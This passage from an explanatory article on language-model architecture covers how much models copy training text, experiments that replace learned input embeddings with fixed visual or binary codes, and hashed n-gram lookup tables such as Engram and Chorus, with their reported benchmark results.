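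Copying also increased with model size. For each token, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest sequence ending at that token that occurred in the Pile. The average was 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, 6.2 for the largest, Pythia-12B, and 4.7 for the later human texts. Much of what Pythia-12B copied was software licences and standard code, and one 64-token passage from a licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspect that such long copies mostly come from text that occurs many times in training. One 100-word passage that all three of their Wikipedia models generated occurs 56 times in the training text.

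Random words would also be almost entirely new text, so McCoy and colleagues checked the quality of GPT-2's new text by hand. It was usually grammatical but fairly often had problems of meaning, such as contradicting itself. They also found that 74% of the sentences from Transformer-XL, one of the Wikipedia models, had an overall grammatical structure that no training sentence had, which recall alone can't explain. Neither result shows whether these abilities come from the word vectors or the layers above them.

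### Models with meaningless input vectors

The 2003 explanation relies on a table in which *cat* and *dog* have similar vectors. To test how much a transformer needs such a table, researchers can replace it with fixed vectors that contain no information about meaning and train the rest of the model.

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, made vectors from pictures of tokens. A program drew each token in a standard font, shrank the drawing to a small square and compressed its pixels into a list of numbers, which stayed fixed during training. Because these vectors record appearance, *cat* is closer to *car* than to *dog*. A model with 500 million parameters still learned to predict text, and its loss fell almost exactly as it did for the same model with trainable embeddings. Bochkov also reports that the model with fixed vectors scored much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice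 test of knowledge, with 22.3% against 11.4%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they are no evidence that either model reasons better.

In later experiments, the input was the token's number written in binary. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) used 65,536 tokens, which need 16 bits each, and repeated the bits 64 times to fill the 1,024 positions of the input vector. Over three training runs for each design, the average perplexity was 2.36 with binary codes and 2.44 with a learned table. Runs of the same design differed by nearly 5%, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and Bochkov does not claim that the codes are better.

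A larger comparison does show a cost. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained models of about 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, one with a learned table and four with variants of the binary codes:

| Test | Learned table | Binary codes |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing among four endings | 57.8% | 51.4% to 53.3% |
| PIQA, choosing between two solutions | 72.7% | 70.5% to 71.5% |
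| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 47.7% | 42.3% to 44.5% |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 12.9 | 16.5 to 18.5 |

The best of the four variants rescaled the codes so that all except the all-zero code had the same length, which suggests that part of the drop in performance comes from badly scaled inputs rather than from the codes' lack of meaning. Adding a layer to replace most of the lost parameters hardly changed the LAMBADA score. Each design was run only once, so small differences among the variants are uncertain, but the learned table did better than all four on each of these measures.

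The transformer can learn without the input table because its layers can build a substitute. Each of the 16 bits has a learned vector, and the first weighted sum adds up the vectors of the bits that are 1. This sum can't make *cat* similar to *dog* without also affecting thousands of tokens that share their bits. The nonlinear steps that follow can respond to particular combinations of bits, so two tokens with unrelated codes can have similar vectors a few layers later. The 2003 argument applies from that point on, because it requires only that similar words have nearby vectors somewhere before the prediction. The input table is just the most convenient place for them.

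Binary codes also produce equal offsets that mean nothing. Tokens 5, 7, 13 and 15 have the codes 0101, 0111, 1101 and 1111, so token 7 minus token 5 equals token 15 minus token 13, whatever words they represent. The layers above have to learn to ignore these offsets.

The old one-hidden-layer network had much less capacity to compensate for poor inputs, which may be why it did so badly with fixed count-based vectors in the 2000 experiments. In a deep transformer, the learned input table contributes a few percentage points on these benchmarks, and the rest of the network can learn to do most of what the table does. An ordinary model may still rely heavily on its table, because it has not been trained to work without one. Bochkov's models also kept a trainable output table, with a separate vector for each possible next token. The tests did not separate seen from unseen contexts, so they don't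 show whether meaningless input vectors reduce performance more on new combinations.

### N-gram tables as learned vectors

While these experiments remove the input table, several designs from 2026 add a much larger one, with vectors for sequences of two or three tokens. They aim to avoid unnecessary computation on fixed expressions. A transformer has no entry for *San Francisco* as a unit, so its first layers have to recognise the name from its parts each time it occurs. Cheng and colleagues' module, Engram, looks up a vector for the last few tokens instead.

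A table with a separate row for every possible sequence would be impossible, since 100,000 tokens form 10 billion pairs. Engram uses hashing, which converts a sequence into a row number with a fixed formula. In a toy version, *San* is token 12 and *Francisco* is token 34, so the pair becomes 1,234. If the table has seven rows, the row number is the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 2. *Old* (5) and *dog* (13) become 513, which also leaves a remainder of 2, so the two pairs collide and share a vector. A second table with nine rows separates them, because the remainders are 1 and 0. Engram looks up each sequence in several tables with different formulas and joins the results, so two sequences rarely share every row.

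The vector that comes back is the same in every context. *Hot dog* gets the same one at a food stall as at a kennel in July. A gate therefore decides how much of it to use, by comparing it with the hidden state h, which already contains information from earlier in the text:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here k is a learned transformation of the looked-up vector, d is the number of dimensions, and σ is the function skip-gram uses to turn a score into a value between 0 and 1. Engram first rescales h and k to a length of about √d, so the expression in brackets is roughly √d times their cosine similarity. With 1,024 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate value of 0.96, and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.04. Engram multiplies a second transformation of the looked-up vector by the gate, applies a small filter over neighbouring positions, and adds the result to the hidden state.

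Cheng and colleagues compared a model using Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative subnetworks and runs only a few of them for each token. Both models had 27 billion parameters and used the same computation per token. The Engram model scored 3.4 percentage points higher on MMLU, 5.0 higher on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 3.0 higher on a programming test. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a long text, its accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 84.2% for the other model. They attribute the gains in reasoning to early layers no longer having to reconstruct fixed expressions, and the gains on long texts to attention having fewer local patterns to handle.

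Making the table too large worsens the model if the table's parameters are taken from the network. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues took a fixed number of parameters that are not used for any given token and divided them between the subnetworks and the table. Giving the table 20% to 25% of them worked best. At the larger of two sizes, this lowered the validation loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which reduced perplexity by about 1.4%. With about 60% of these parameters in the table, the model was no better than one without a table.

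### A larger table or a larger network?

An n-gram table adds little computation because the model reads only a few rows per token, and the other rows can stay in ordinary computer memory. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with 125 billion parameters in its network and another 51 billion in n-gram tables. In the team's tests, larger tables kept lowering the loss, but accuracy on practical tasks levelled off. The extra entries presumably helped predict details of wording that those tasks do not measure.

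Kocur measured how much network a table can replace, using a module called Chorus that adds vectors for pairs and triples of tokens. Each model with tables has an equivalent size, which is the size a plain transformer would need for the same loss. The tables in this comparison had about as many parameters as the transformer they were attached to. Kocur also repeated the measurement on the 1,390 test passages, out of 8,192, that shared no 13-token sequence with the training text:

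| Size of the transformer | Equivalent size, all passages | Equivalent size, passages with no shared sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.34 times | 1.31 times |
| 47 million | 1.29 times | 1.26 times |
| 107 million | 1.20 times | 1.16 times |
| 204 million | 1.18 times | 1.12 times |
| 349 million | 1.16 times | 1.10 times |

The tables still help in passages with no long match in the training text, so they do more than reproduce reprinted text. Such passages can still consist largely of familiar pairs and triples. But the tables' advantage is smaller in these passages and shrinks faster as the transformer grows, apparently because a larger network learns more of these short patterns by itself.

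For a given total number of parameters, enlarging the transformer worked better than adding tables. Each parameter in the tables replaced at most about a third of a parameter in the transformer. With its largest tables, the 47-million-parameter model grew to 1.07 billion parameters and still predicted worse than a plain model with 107 million. However, a model with tables of equal size needed 8% to 19% fewer arithmetic operations per token in training than a plain model with the same loss.

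The measured gain also depends on how carefully the plain model is trained. When Kocur chose the best learning rate separately for models with and without tables, instead of using one rate for both, the advantage of the tables shrank by 34% to 54%. Comparisons that skip this step may overstate what n-gram tables contribute. Kocur's results come from one collection of old Polish texts and fairly small models, so the multipliers may differ for a large English model.

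### Why exact lookup and similarity work well together

Similarity between words is a poor guide to expressions whose meaning does not follow from their parts. The vectors of *hot* and *dog* give little indication that a *hot dog* is food. Relying on similarity can also cause a model to confuse names, as when a translation system replaced Tunisia with Norway. A table row for an exact word sequence can store information specific to that sequence if it occurs often enough in the training text.

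In Chorus, all rows in the pair tables start at zero, so looking up a pair of tokens that never occurred in the training text adds nothing unless the pair collides with one that did. Otherwise, the prediction depends on what the network has learned about the individual tokens and similar ones.

The new tables also differ from the 3-gram model that Bengio and colleagues mixed with their network. That model supplied finished probabilities, and its counts for one phrase had no effect on another. Engram and Chorus use exact lookup to retrieve vectors, which are distributed representations that the network processes further. If similar words follow *San Francisco* and *Los Angeles*, training can give the two names similar vectors, and what the network learns about one city can carry over to the other.

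Some of the gain from n-gram modules may come from giving later layers information about nearby tokens again, rather than from storing phrases. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) averages the input vectors of the last few tokens and adds the result to the hidden state when the two point in similar directions. This requires no training and no new table. It cannot store anything specific to *hot dog*, because the average is halfway between the vectors for *hot* and *dog* and is the same for *dog hot*. Yet it raised the average score of six existing models on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points.

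Another design makes the lookup itself depend on similarity. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) criticises Engram because its keys depend on how the tokeniser splits the text and collisions are unavoidable. The Lngram module derives its keys from the hidden state. It applies a learned transformation to the state, converts each resulting number to 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and divides the bits into groups of four. Each group forms one of 16 symbols, so a table needs only 256 rows to cover all pairs of symbols and 4,096 to cover all triples, without hashing. Two different words with similar hidden states can produce the same symbols and retrieve the same row, even if one of them never occurred in that combination. In models with about 2 billion parameters, Engram improved the average over five benchmarks by about 0.8 percentage points and Lngram by 1.4.
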